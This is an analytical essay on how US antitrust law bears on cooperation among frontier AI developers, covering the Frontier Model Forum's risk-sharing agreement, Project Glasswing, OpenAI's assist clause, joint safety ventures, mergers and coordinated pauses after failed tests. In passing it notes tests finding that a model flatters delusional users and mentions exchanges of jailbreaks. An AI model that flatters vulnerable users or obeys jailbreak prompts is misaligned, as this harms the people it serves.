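OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of preparation, in which the members' technical experts and lawyers settled what the companies could share and what legal protections they needed.

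The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It also covers threats, such as attempts to access a model without authorisation, and "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and computer security questions that have both legitimate and dangerous uses.

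The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, model evaluation and safety research. If Google reports a jailbreak that also works on Claude, Anthropic can use the report to fix Claude, but none of the listed uses would let Anthropic's sales staff tell a bank that Google's model is easier to break.

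These limits reduce antitrust risk, although the Forum gives a practical reason for them. It says a narrow agreement brings together the teams that can fix a problem and spares them irrelevant reports. It also says its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but its public documents do not explain how. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear how the agreement was implemented and used. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a lawyer reviews each exchange, or whether a safety researcher who receives a rival's report may discuss it with the people who plan products. The Forum acknowledges in its brief that legal uncertainty can itself discourage sharing.

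Capabilities of concern are the category most likely to cause antitrust problems, because reporting them also reveals how good a model is. Unlike a report of a jailbreak, which reveals a defect, a report that a new model can carry out a long cyberattack unaided could reasonably lead a rival to infer that the model will be good at ordinary programming too.

In April 2026, the Forum's information sharing also took on a more commercial purpose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using it to detect adversarial distillation, in which an outsider uses a model's answers to train a competing model. The companies were concerned about Chinese competitors. Copying can be a safety problem, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also threatens the companies' income. ICLE cites the same news report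 as evidence that the companies were unsure how much they could lawfully tell each other.

Sharing a description of how copiers disguise their requests is similar to sharing other technical warnings. Agreeing on which customers to cut off would be riskier, because each of the three companies would give up its own judgment about whom to serve, and a legitimate start-up could lose access to all three at once. The companies could avoid this by sharing the evidence and deciding separately what to do about each account.

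### When exchanging information is unlawful

An exchange of information can create antitrust liability in two ways. It may help to prove a secret agreement. For example, if two developers email each other their planned prices and then raise them together, a court can infer that they agreed to do so. The exchange can also be illegal in itself, even without an agreement on prices, if it reduces competition between the companies. Courts generally judge this second kind of case under the rule of reason, considering what the companies shared, how recent and specific it was, and how few competitors the market has.

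Two cases about pricing software illustrate the distinction between public and confidential data. In the recent RealPage case, the Justice Department sued a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. ICLE reports that the dispute was about confidential information from competing landlords, including the rents in signed leases, discounts, renewal terms and occupancy forecasts. The proposed settlement would still let the software use a landlord's own data and anything available to the public. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, which concerned hotel-pricing software, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claims. Each hotel's recommendations drew on its own records and on public rates from travel websites, and the software did not pass one hotel's confidential data to another.

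By the same reasoning, OpenAI may read Anthropic's published prices and respond to them, but it should not ask what discount Anthropic is about to offer a large customer. The table below sorts the information that safety teams might want to exchange.

| Information | Antitrust risk | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack signatures, such as the wording of a jailbreak | Low | Block the same attack on its own models |
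| Methods for testing dangerous behaviour | Low | Run the test itself and decide alone how to respond |
| Test results on unreleased models | Doubtful | Fix a shared weakness, but also guess what is about to reach the market |
| Planned release dates | High | Time its own launches, or relax because no competing product is near |
| Unpublished prices and discounts | High | Avoid undercutting the other company |
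| Plans to buy or build computing power | High | Estimate how large a model the other can train and how many customers it can serve |

A message can contain several kinds of information. A warning that a jailbreak works on "the model we are launching on 3 May" includes a useful security fact and a release date, and the sender can delete the date.

Competitively sensitive information is harder to remove from test results on unreleased models. Suppose Anthropic tests an unreleased OpenAI model to see whether it can help build a weapon, and the testers notice that it completes programming tasks no existing product can manage. If Anthropic's managers hear of this, they might rush out their own model, which would intensify the race between developers. If they learn instead that the OpenAI model is mediocre, they might delay improving their own or keep prices high, which is the harm antitrust law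 is concerned with.

The companies could reduce both risks by keeping the testers apart from staff who set prices and launch dates, or by giving the work to an independent evaluator that reports only on the dangerous capability. Rivals would still learn some commercial information, since even a bare "fail" means that the launch may be delayed. Developers go beyond exchanging results if they agree in advance on the score a model must reach before release. *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company which helps to set such a threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model reaches the market.

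Until 2023 the federal agencies offered hospitals and other health-care providers a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which the agencies would not normally challenge an exchange of information. An independent third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five contributors. No contributor could supply more than a quarter of the data, and the results had to be combined so that readers could not see individual figures. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the agencies have withdrawn both this safe harbour and the broader guidelines on collaboration.

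Those conditions suit a survey of nurses' wages better than a warning about an attack. A jailbreak report that is three months old may be useless, and combining it with others could remove the detail that a defender needs. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic would not have met the conditions, since it had only two contributors. That would not have made it illegal, because the safe harbour only described exchanges the agencies would not challenge. For threat sharing, a rule based on the type of information is more useful than one based on its age or the number of contributors.

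### The 2014 statement and the 2015 Act

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was "not likely to raise antitrust concerns". A bank that learns the signature of a new piece of malware can use it to protect its network, but not to fix interest rates with other banks. The statement covered threat indicators, attack signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

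Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, alluded to this statement in September 2026 when he discussed cooperation on AI safety. The statement fits much of the Frontier Model Forum's work, since a jailbreak report resembles a report of a software flaw. It fits less well when developers discuss how capable their models are, when they will release them or how quickly the technology should advance.

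Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other deal with a cyber threat. Unlike the 2014 statement, the exemption also binds courts in private cases.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between frontier developers, but he recommends that Congress add an express exemption for AI. The argument is strongest for ordinary security threats. If hackers try to steal OpenAI's model weights, the files that contain the trained model, and OpenAI sends Google the addresses the hackers used, those addresses are close to a textbook threat indicator. A jailbreak that makes a model write malware is a more debatable case. A finding that a model flatters users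 who have delusions has little to do with cybersecurity, and the same is true of many other behaviours that OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025.

The exemption can also expire. Congress wrote the Act to end on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed for several weeks that autumn before a temporary extension revived it. Felstead described the exemption as current law in March 2026, but its status in late 2026 is unclear, so a developer should confirm that it is in force before relying on it. A lapse would not make threat sharing illegal. Technical warnings would remain relatively safe under the ordinary rules, but companies would have to defend the exchange on its merits, without the statute's protection.

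### Project Glasswing and the firms left outside

Project Glasswing raises a different difficulty, because its members receive access to a model that their competitors do not. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not yet release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Instead, it gave more than 40 organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before the model's full release. The law firm Cravath (2026) lists Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among these organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) also names Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco.

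The case for restricting access to Mythos is that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If everyone had received it on the same day, criminals could have used it to look for flaws while software companies were still repairing them. The head start also helps many people outside Glasswing, because when Apple repairs its operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer.

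Madhavi Singh set out the antitrust case against the project in April 2026 on ProMarket, a website of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Her first concern is that the members' private exchange of technical data and best practices could align their market conduct at the expense of outside firms. Sharing technical data about flaws carries relatively little antitrust risk, as noted in the 2014 statement, so this objection would be strongest if the discussions extended to product plans.

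Singh's second concern, exclusion, is more serious. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser while makers of competing browsers wait. When the model becomes public, those competitors' browsers may be easier to attack than Google's, and customers may switch. CrowdStrike, a large security company, has access that smaller security firms lack. Google is a member although it competes with Anthropic in AI, but OpenAI is not a member. Singh finds it unclear how Anthropic decided who qualified.

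Singh argues that a court might treat the arrangement as a group boycott, an agreement between companies to refuse to deal with others, which can be illegal per se. That depends largely on who chose the members. A supplier that decides alone which customers to serve normally does not violate Section 1. If Google or CrowdStrike had joined on the condition that Anthropic keep their competitors out, that would be the agreement a plaintiff needs. Singh describes the exclusion as a collective decision but gives no evidence that the members had a say in it, so the per se argument is weak on the facts she presents.

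The objection has more force under the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, advised the agencies in 2026 to judge collaborations by their likely effects, and its list of harmful effects includes exclusion as well as price coordination. Anthropic could answer that the project makes software more secure, which customers value. A court might then ask whether Anthropic could have achieved this while excluding fewer firms. A small browser company also has users to protect, and it is not obvious why a larger rival should be able to check its own code months earlier. But each additional member makes a leak or misuse more likely, so Anthropic would have good reason to refuse some applicants.

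Singh also doubts the motive. She recalls that OpenAI initially held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, and that the predicted large-scale harms did not follow its release. Some critics see the warnings about Mythos as marketing. In *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, Lee (2026) recounts the suspicion that Anthropic restricted the model because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Anthropic maintained that safety was its only reason. If capacity was the constraint, the restriction would look less like a plot against rivals, since a company may ration a scarce product, but the safety justification would also be weaker.

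Anthropic does not appear to have answered Singh directly. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) was much more favourable, calling the limited release and the briefing of the government a "public-spirited process". This does not answer her objection, because a project can serve the public and still disadvantage particular competitors.

Singh proposes that the companies seek a business review letter rather than close the project. She notes that the Justice Department expedited such letters during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment and medicines. The review could examine how long members keep exclusive access, and whether they use the model only to secure their systems or also to improve the products they sell. It could also keep the members' best practices from becoming an industry standard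 that outsiders cannot meet. As another option, she mentions a planned centre for sharing information about AI security threats under the supervision of the Department of Homeland Security. The centre would reduce companies' need to build private groups.

Anthropic could adopt some of these protections without waiting for the government. It could publish its criteria for admission and apply them equally to members' rivals, set a date for reviewing the restriction, and promptly warn outside firms of any flaw Mythos finds in their software. None of this would require Anthropic to release the model early. A small browser company would still be at a disadvantage if it could not run the model on its own code, but it would know how to apply for access and roughly how long it might wait.

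## A joint project by the leading developers, and how a court could dissolve it

Developers that exchange warnings or test results still train their own models. OpenAI promised to go much further in its Charter, a statement of principles it published in April 2018. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Writers on AI policy call this promise the assist clause. OpenAI made it because it feared that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions.

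### When the promise would take effect

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It did not say who would estimate that chance, or what makes a project value-aligned. Suppose OpenAI's forecasters gave a rival a 60 per cent chance of success within two years and OpenAI itself 65 per cent. The rival would have passed the suggested threshold, but OpenAI could argue that it was still likely to succeed first. Felstead thinks it is too early to worry about OpenAI changing its criteria, because it has never set any.

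Section 1 does not cover a promise on a company's own website, or a decision by OpenAI alone to move its researchers to safety work. But OpenAI can assist a rival only if the rival accepts the help. Once the two agree on terms, Felstead argues, a court might see an agreement to restrict output, because one competitor has arranged with another to withdraw its own product.

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines the clause under European law, whose rule on agreements between competitors is the counterpart of Section 1. It warns that developers may break the law as soon as they reach an understanding that each will adopt such a promise, even if the trigger never occurs. It therefore advises OpenAI not to urge its rivals to copy the clause. That advice is also sound in the United States. An offer that nobody accepts is not an agreement under Section 1, but the FTC has treated invitations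 to collude as an unfair method of competition.

Hua and Belfield consider cooperation most dangerous when the helper could soon have built the technology itself and few credible competitors remain, so they recommend cooperating early. OpenAI's clause is designed to take effect late, which makes the problem worse. If a rival is within two years of AGI, OpenAI is probably not far behind, and its withdrawal would remove one of the few credible competitors.

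### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI does not appear to have formally withdrawn the clause, but its recent statements suggest a different approach. Its earlier essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, cited the clause as part of a structure meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the new for-profit company adopt the Charter before they agreed not to object. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had criticised the original restructuring plan, welcomed this in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It added that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, where it does not appear.

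In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles*, which omits the clause. In it, Altman (2026) wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That is a reasonable reading of the change in emphasis, but Altman did not announce that the Charter had lapsed, and it was still on OpenAI's website, with the clause, in late June. In October *OpenAI Report Card*, by critics of the company, still graded it against its agreement with California. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which credits commercial competition with driving progress and proposes shared safety standards, which companies can follow without any of them standing down.

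In December 2026, the promise is probably still formally in place. The attorneys general might object if OpenAI abandoned the Charter altogether, but they would struggle to enforce a promise with such a vague trigger, so a rival planning a joint project should not count on OpenAI's help.

### One venture, three designs

Developers could also start a joint project without waiting for a trigger. In a hypothetical market, five developers, A to E, earn 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5 per cent of all revenue from frontier models. A, B and C want to form a joint venture, a business they own together, to which each will contribute the same amount of computing power and 100 safety researchers for five years.

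The most modest design is a safety lab. Its staff would attack the members' models, look for signs of deception and develop better safeguards. A, B and C would still train their own models and each decide when to release them.

In a shared-model venture, the members would also train one frontier model together and build their own products on it. No member could gain a lead over the other two by cutting the tests short, because all three would receive the model on the same day. However, the venture would replace three training efforts with one. If the shared model improved slowly, dissatisfied customers could turn only to D and E.

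If A and B merged fully, leaving C outside, the new company could slow all its work without breaching Section 1, but the merger itself would have to satisfy merger law.

Hua and Belfield describe a catch-22 in which leaving more competition outside such a project makes it more likely to be lawful but less effective at slowing the race. They suggest leaving enough viable competitors to satisfy the law while still reducing the pressure to race. That would be difficult for A, B and C, since D and E together have only 15 per cent of the market.

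The designs also differ in how easily the members could prove a benefit, and the safety lab has the strongest case. If A has the best methods for reading a model's internal workings and C has the best biologists, they can show what each gains from the other. It is much harder to prove that a slower race would produce safer models. Competition law usually assumes the opposite, as Hua and Belfield point out, so the members would need evidence.

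### Why real integration matters

Courts treat a joint venture more leniently than a bare promise because the venture can produce something its members could not produce as well alone. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), a case Felstead cites, that the rule of reason is the norm when cooperation contributes to productivity through "integration of efforts". Signing a document headed "joint venture" is not enough, because the members have to actually combine resources such as money, equipment or staff.

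Two Supreme Court cases show the difference between competitors agreeing on prices and a joint venture setting its own. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors had agreed on the maximum fees they would charge patients under certain insurance plans. They kept their separate practices and did not pool their capital or share the risk of loss. The Court held the agreement illegal per se, even though a maximum fee sounds good for patients. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), Texaco and Shell had combined their refining and petrol sales in the western United States in one company, Equilon, which charged the same price for both brands. The Court rejected service station owners' claim that this was price fixing, because a lawful joint venture may set the price of its own products, as any other company does.

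If the shared-model venture sold access to its model itself, it could use the *Dagher* argument to set one price without facing the per se rule. That argument would not cover an agreement between A, B and C on the prices of their separate products or on how large their own models may be. Companies that form a joint venture do not become one firm for every purpose. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Court held that 32 teams were still separate businesses when they licensed their logos through a common company.

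The venture could still lose under the rule of reason, which courts normally apply in three steps. First, the plaintiff has to show substantial harm to competition. The defendants must then show a competitive benefit. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the defendants could have achieved the benefit with substantially less harm.

A plaintiff suing the shared-model venture might show that its members used to release a better model every few months and now release one a year. The members could reply that they save billions of dollars on duplicate training runs and test the result more thoroughly. The plaintiff would then point to the safety lab to argue that A, B and C could have improved testing without merging their training efforts. If so, only the cost savings are left to justify the larger project.

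### Which limits may come with the venture

Members of a joint venture usually also want to restrict each other, and the law permits restraints that are ancillary to the venture. The agencies' withdrawn guidelines, as Felstead quotes them, required such a restraint to be "reasonably related to the integration and reasonably necessary to achieve its procompetitive benefits". Judges have developed the doctrine since the nineteenth century, and it still applies without the guidelines. Courts also expect the restraint not to be much broader or last much longer than the joint activity requires.

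In *Polk Bros.*, a seller of appliances and a seller of building materials agreed to put up one building and trade in it side by side. Each promised not to sell the other's main products there. Years later the building-materials company wanted to sell appliances, and argued that its promise was an illegal division of the market. The appeals court held that the promise could be ancillary. Customers might visit the appliance store for advice and then buy more cheaply next door, and without some protection against this the companies might never have built the store. The court judged the agreement as of the time the companies made it, when the promise helped to create a new place to shop.

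A, B and C could defend several limits in the same way:

- A ban on using another member's unreleased model for anything except testing protects the member that supplied it.
- A rule that members may not recruit each other's seconded researchers during the project encourages them to send their best people. It becomes harder to defend if it covers every employee or continues for years afterwards.
- A promise to give the venture a fixed amount of computing power ensures that each pays its share. A promise not to buy more for their own use does not.

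The hardest case is a limit on the size of the members' own models. A might say that it would never join if B could use the money saved through the venture to overtake it. A could cite *Polk Bros.*, where the appliance seller also wanted protection before it would invest, but the promise in that case stopped one company from exploiting what the other contributed to the joint store. A cap on B's training runs protects A from ordinary competition outside the venture. If a court accepted the cap because A had insisted on it, any cartel could defend its agreement by attaching a small joint project.

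A narrower promise might pass antitrust review. The members could agree not to train larger models on the venture's unpublished findings until the lab has checked them. This would limit how they use the shared work, but they could still build larger models by other means.

### What the research Act protects

Congress gave joint research some protection in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The Act's supporters argued that the threat of litigation and per se illegality was holding back American technology. In 1993 Congress extended the Act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. In 2004 it extended the protection to organisations that develop standards, but not to the companies that take part in them.

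The Act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing, the exchange of research information and the production of a product or service. Felstead concludes that developers who jointly design and run safety tests would probably qualify, so the safety lab fits the Act well. Training a shared model could count as research or production.

The Act bars courts from treating covered activities as per se illegal under federal antitrust law or similar state laws. A court must instead judge the venture on its reasonableness and consider its effects in research markets as well as product markets. The protection applies to anyone "making or performing a contract" to carry out a joint venture, so A, B and C should sign a contract before their researchers start work. An informal habit of helping each other might not be protected.

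The members can also reduce what they would owe if they lost a suit by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notification must name the members and describe the venture's nature and objectives. One of the agencies then publishes a short notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. After that, for conduct within the scope of the notice, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of treble damages. The limit applies to state claims too. Members that win may be able to recover their own legal fees, which discourages the weakest suits.

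The agencies can still investigate and sue a venture after it files a notice, and the venture must update the notice if its work changes. If the notice describes a safety lab and the members later train a commercial model together, the lower damages would not apply to the new activity. A production venture must also meet conditions on location and ownership. Its main production facilities must be in the United States, which could matter if the members planned to train their model in a data centre abroad.

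The Act's most important limit for a safety coalition is its definition of a joint venture, which excludes agreements that divide a market and, with narrow exceptions, agreements that restrict a member's marketing, distribution or provision of products and services. Felstead reads these exclusions as covering output restrictions, and therefore probably a coordinated pause. The definition also excludes exchanges of prices, costs and sales figures unless the venture reasonably requires them, and promises not to do other research unless the members reasonably need them to protect confidential information or the venture's results.

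An agreement excluded from the Act is not automatically illegal, but it gets none of the Act's benefits, so a court can apply the per se rule and award treble damages. If A, B and C signed a single contract, the Act would protect its clauses on testing but probably not a clause that made them all withhold a model after a failed test. They would do better to put that clause in a separate contract, or leave it out, so that a dispute about it is less likely to involve the whole lab.

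### A merger of the two largest developers

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company to acquire another's shares or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", a plaintiff need only show a reasonable likelihood of harm. Before merging, large companies must notify the agencies and wait, usually for 30 days, so that the government has time to ask for more information or go to court.

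The agencies first measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. They square each company's percentage market share and add the results. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with 100 sellers of equal size scores 100.

| Developer | Share | Squared before the merger | Squared after A and B merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 1,225 | 4,225 for the combined 65% |
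| B | 30% | 900 | Included above |
| C | 20% | 400 | 400 |
| D | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| E | 5% | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 100% | 2,650 | 4,750 |

The increase of 2,100 is twice the product of the two merging shares. Under the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, which the agencies' new leaders kept when the administration changed in 2025, a merger is presumed harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a firm with a share above 30 per cent. The merger of A and B exceeds all of these thresholds. It would also have exceeded those in the more lenient 2010 guidelines, which were a level of 2,500 and an increase of 200. A merger of D and E would raise the index by exactly 100, which is not enough to trigger the 2023 presumption.

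The companies could dispute how the market is defined. If customers regard cheaper open models as good substitutes, the five developers might have only half of a larger market, with many small suppliers sharing the rest. A and B would then have 17.5 and 15 per cent. The index would be below 1,200 even after the merger, but the combined share of 32.5 per cent and the 525-point rise in the index would still trigger the presumption. Revenue may also be a poor measure of competition to build the next model, because a company with low sales but a great deal of computing power could be a strong rival.

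A and B could rebut the presumption by showing that new competitors are about to enter, or that one of them would otherwise fail and has no less harmful buyer. They could also argue that together they would make better products, but they would have to verify the benefits and show that only a merger can deliver them. Better safety testing is a weak argument for merging, since the safety lab could provide much of it while A and B remained competitors.

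A general appeal to public safety would fail, as it did for the engineers. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court held that an anticompetitive merger could not go ahead even if its social or economic benefits might outweigh the harm. It left that choice to Congress.

There is also a safety argument against the merger. In his April principles, Altman warned against concentrating power in a few companies that control superintelligence. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that view, but the concern is serious. A single leading developer might have more time to be careful, but customers and governments would have fewer alternatives if it was careless.

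Section 7 can also apply to a joint venture. In *United States v. Penn-Olin Chemical* (1964), two companies jointly built a chemical plant in Kentucky. The Supreme Court asked whether one of them would have built a plant alone while the other remained a possible entrant. The loss of competition is clearer for A, B and C, because all three already train frontier models. D and E might have a better case for a shared model if neither could afford a large training run alone, since their venture would add a competitor. Hua and Belfield likewise see less risk where the partners could not have done the research separately.

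### How a coalition could end

A, B and C go ahead with the shared-model venture and put the safety lab inside it. The lab tests models, runs a warning service for attacks and uses the pooled computing power for long experiments. The members also promise not to release any model that fails the lab's tests. D complains to the Justice Department that the venture is holding back the market.

During an investigation, the Department can demand documents, written answers and testimony before it files a suit. The venture can keep operating during this time, so all of its safety functions could continue. But the members' lawyers would probably tell staff to write less and share fewer results on unreleased models. The warning service would be the easiest part to keep, especially if the lab has records showing that warnings went only to security staff and contained no release dates or business plans.

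**Injunction.** The Department, D or a customer could sue and ask the judge to suspend some of the venture's activities before the trial. A private plaintiff must generally show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. This is often easier for the government, because courts tend to presume harm when the government enforces a statute.

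The members can raise safety when the court considers the public interest, an opportunity they lack in the argument over legality. They could present evidence that closing the warning service would leave systems exposed to attack. A judge might then suspend the joint release promise and the shared training run while allowing warnings and tests to continue. But the judge may also consider enforcing antitrust law part of the public interest, so the members could not rely on such a ruling. Even a short suspension could ruin an experiment that needs months of uninterrupted computing time.

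The members might settle before trial by agreeing to a consent decree. The Justice Department has to publish the proposed decree, explain its likely effect on competition and allow 60 days for public comment, and the judge must decide whether the decree is in the public interest. Outside safety researchers could submit comments arguing for keeping parts of the lab.

The wording of the decree would determine what remained of the project. A decree could end joint training and let each member set its own release dates, but preserve common tests, attack warnings and an independent evaluator. A broad ban on exchanging unpublished technical information, like the one the carmakers accepted in the smog case, would end most joint work on unreleased models. The members should therefore ask for specific exceptions and a date for the court to review the ban.

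A court can order divestiture, which requires companies to sell shares or assets and can undo a completed merger. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), California sued over a supermarket merger the day after the FTC had settled its own objections. The Supreme Court held that states and private plaintiffs can also seek divestiture. A state could therefore sue A and B even after the federal government had accepted their merger.

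An AI developer would be harder to divide than a chain of shops. A court can assign each shop to one owner, but A and B might both claim a model they had trained together. Giving each a copy would restore two competitors, but thieves could then steal the model from either one. Computing equipment is easier to divide, although a long safety test may need all of it at once. The researchers can choose where to work and may leave for D.

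The lab would have the best chance of surviving if it were already a separate organisation with its own staff, records and money. The court could let its owners sell or give up their shares, and the lab could then keep its test methods and continue to warn everyone about attacks. It would still need access to new models, which its former owners might be less willing to provide once they no longer controlled it.

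The coalition could also collapse before any court rules on it, if members settle and leave. In a federal antitrust case, each participant in an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole loss, and the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a company that pays cannot make the others contribute. This gives every member a reason to settle early. If three members, A, B and C, caused a proven loss of $200 million, the damages would be trebled to $600 million. If A then settled for $60 million, courts would generally deduct that sum after trebling, so B and C would still face $540 million, and the plaintiff could collect all of it from either one.

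A notice under the research Act would reduce this pressure for covered work by lowering the total to $200 million, leaving $140 million after A's settlement. The notice probably would not help with the joint release promise, which is the part most likely to lead to a lawsuit. A could withdraw by clearly telling the others it was leaving. This would normally protect it from responsibility for what they did later, but not for what it had already done.

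A could still test its own models and follow the release rule by itself. B and C could keep the lab open, but they would lose a third of its computing power and could no longer test A's unreleased models. A's 100 researchers would return to A if their contract had them on loan, but could stay if the lab employed them directly.

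## An agreement to pause when a model fails a safety test

Companies in a joint venture accept limits on each other so they can build something together, but in a pause agreement the limit itself, a promise to stop work, is the main purpose. *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, presents the most developed design, which ties the pause to tests for dangerous capabilities.

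### How the scheme works

Felstead sets out the scheme in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure. They also pause work on similar models and hold back related research.
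4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

A developer that shelves its own failed model raises no antitrust problem. The difficulty begins at the third step, where one company's model fails a test and a competitor stops work on a model that has not failed any. One reason for this step is that models of similar size, trained by similar methods, may share a dangerous capability, and tests on a half-trained model may not reveal it. The step also protects developers that test honestly, because a developer that expects its rivals to overtake it during a pause has a reason to test less thoroughly.

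The word "similar" would matter a great deal in court, because it could mean any model above a certain size or only models trained on the same kind of biological data. The first reading would stop far more work. Developers would also need to explain the ban on publishing carefully, because the government accused the carmakers in the smog case of restricting publicity about their research. Developers could answer that a paper describing a dangerous capability may help others reproduce it, but that would not justify silence about a model having failed the test.

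### Four versions of the scheme

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. In the mildest, voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and face only public pressure. Anthropic recently did something close to this when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive disclosed the delay in November 2026, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No failed test prompted the delay, and no rival had to match it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that even the subscribers who sued the four developers in September do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

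In a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with each other. Each promises to commission third-party tests of its models, to notify the other signatories of a failure, and to pause certain research and development until the thresholds are met. With a mutual auditor, each developer instead signs its own contract with the same outside body, and promises to pause if the auditor reports that its own model or another developer's has failed. In the last version, a law or regulation requires the pause.

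| Version | Is there an agreement among developers? | Does it restrict output? | Likely legal test | Best justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | No, if each decides alone | Yes, but only by each company's own choice | None under Section 1 | None needed |
| Mutual auditor | Disputed, but the cross-commitments suggest one | Yes, when one failure stops several companies | Rule of reason is arguable, per se condemnation possible | Independent tests, with no discretion for rivals |
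| Pausing agreement | Yes, in writing | Yes | Per se, unless the pause supports real joint work or the court finds the arrangement too unfamiliar | A joint investigation that needs the pause |
| Legal requirement | No | Yes, by law | None under Section 1 | Obedience to the law |

### Whether a pause restricts output

Output restrictions include agreements to develop less, so a halt to training would qualify even if no product were withdrawn from the market. Defence lawyers could dispute this because developer B can still sell its existing models while it pauses training, and can use the idle chips to serve more customers. Its sales might rise for a while and its prices might fall. Its customers would lose only the better model they would have had later.

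That is a serious loss in this industry, because developers compete largely by improving their models. But the point might help the defence avoid the per se rule. Courts have often condemned agreements to make less of an existing product, but they have seen few, if any, agreements to suspend research until a product passes a safety test. Felstead notes that in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* the Supreme Court allowed for a fuller inquiry where judges lack experience with a type of arrangement.

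To avoid the per se rule, developers would have to argue that the arrangement is new, not just that the industry is. The doctors in *Maricopa*, who had agreed on maximum fees, argued that courts had little experience with health care. The Supreme Court replied that the per se rule does not need to be justified again for every industry.

Good motives would not make the agreement legal either. Holland & Knight cite *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), in which lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., agreed to stop taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that better pay had improved the defence of the poor, but it still held the boycott illegal per se. AI developers could point out that the lawyers withheld work to get more money, whereas a pause would cost developers money.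 A plaintiff would respond that a pause also saves each developer the cost of the next training run without the risk of falling behind.

The wording of a commitment also affects the risk. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow capability development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second much more favorably. But the wording would not help if the developers' emails showed that they had agreed on the timetable.

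### Why a credible pause is easier to attack

Felstead argues that the terms that would make a pause work are also the terms a plaintiff would use to prove an unlawful agreement. His argument has four premises:

1. A pause reduces risk only if several leading developers take part.
2. They will take part only if the pause is credible, which requires commitment, notice, verification and penalties for defection.
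3. These features establish that competitors have an agreement, and what its terms are.
4. The agreement restricts output, and a court may refuse to accept safety as a justification.

If all four are true, a developer has to choose between a pause that holds and a pause that is safe from lawsuits.

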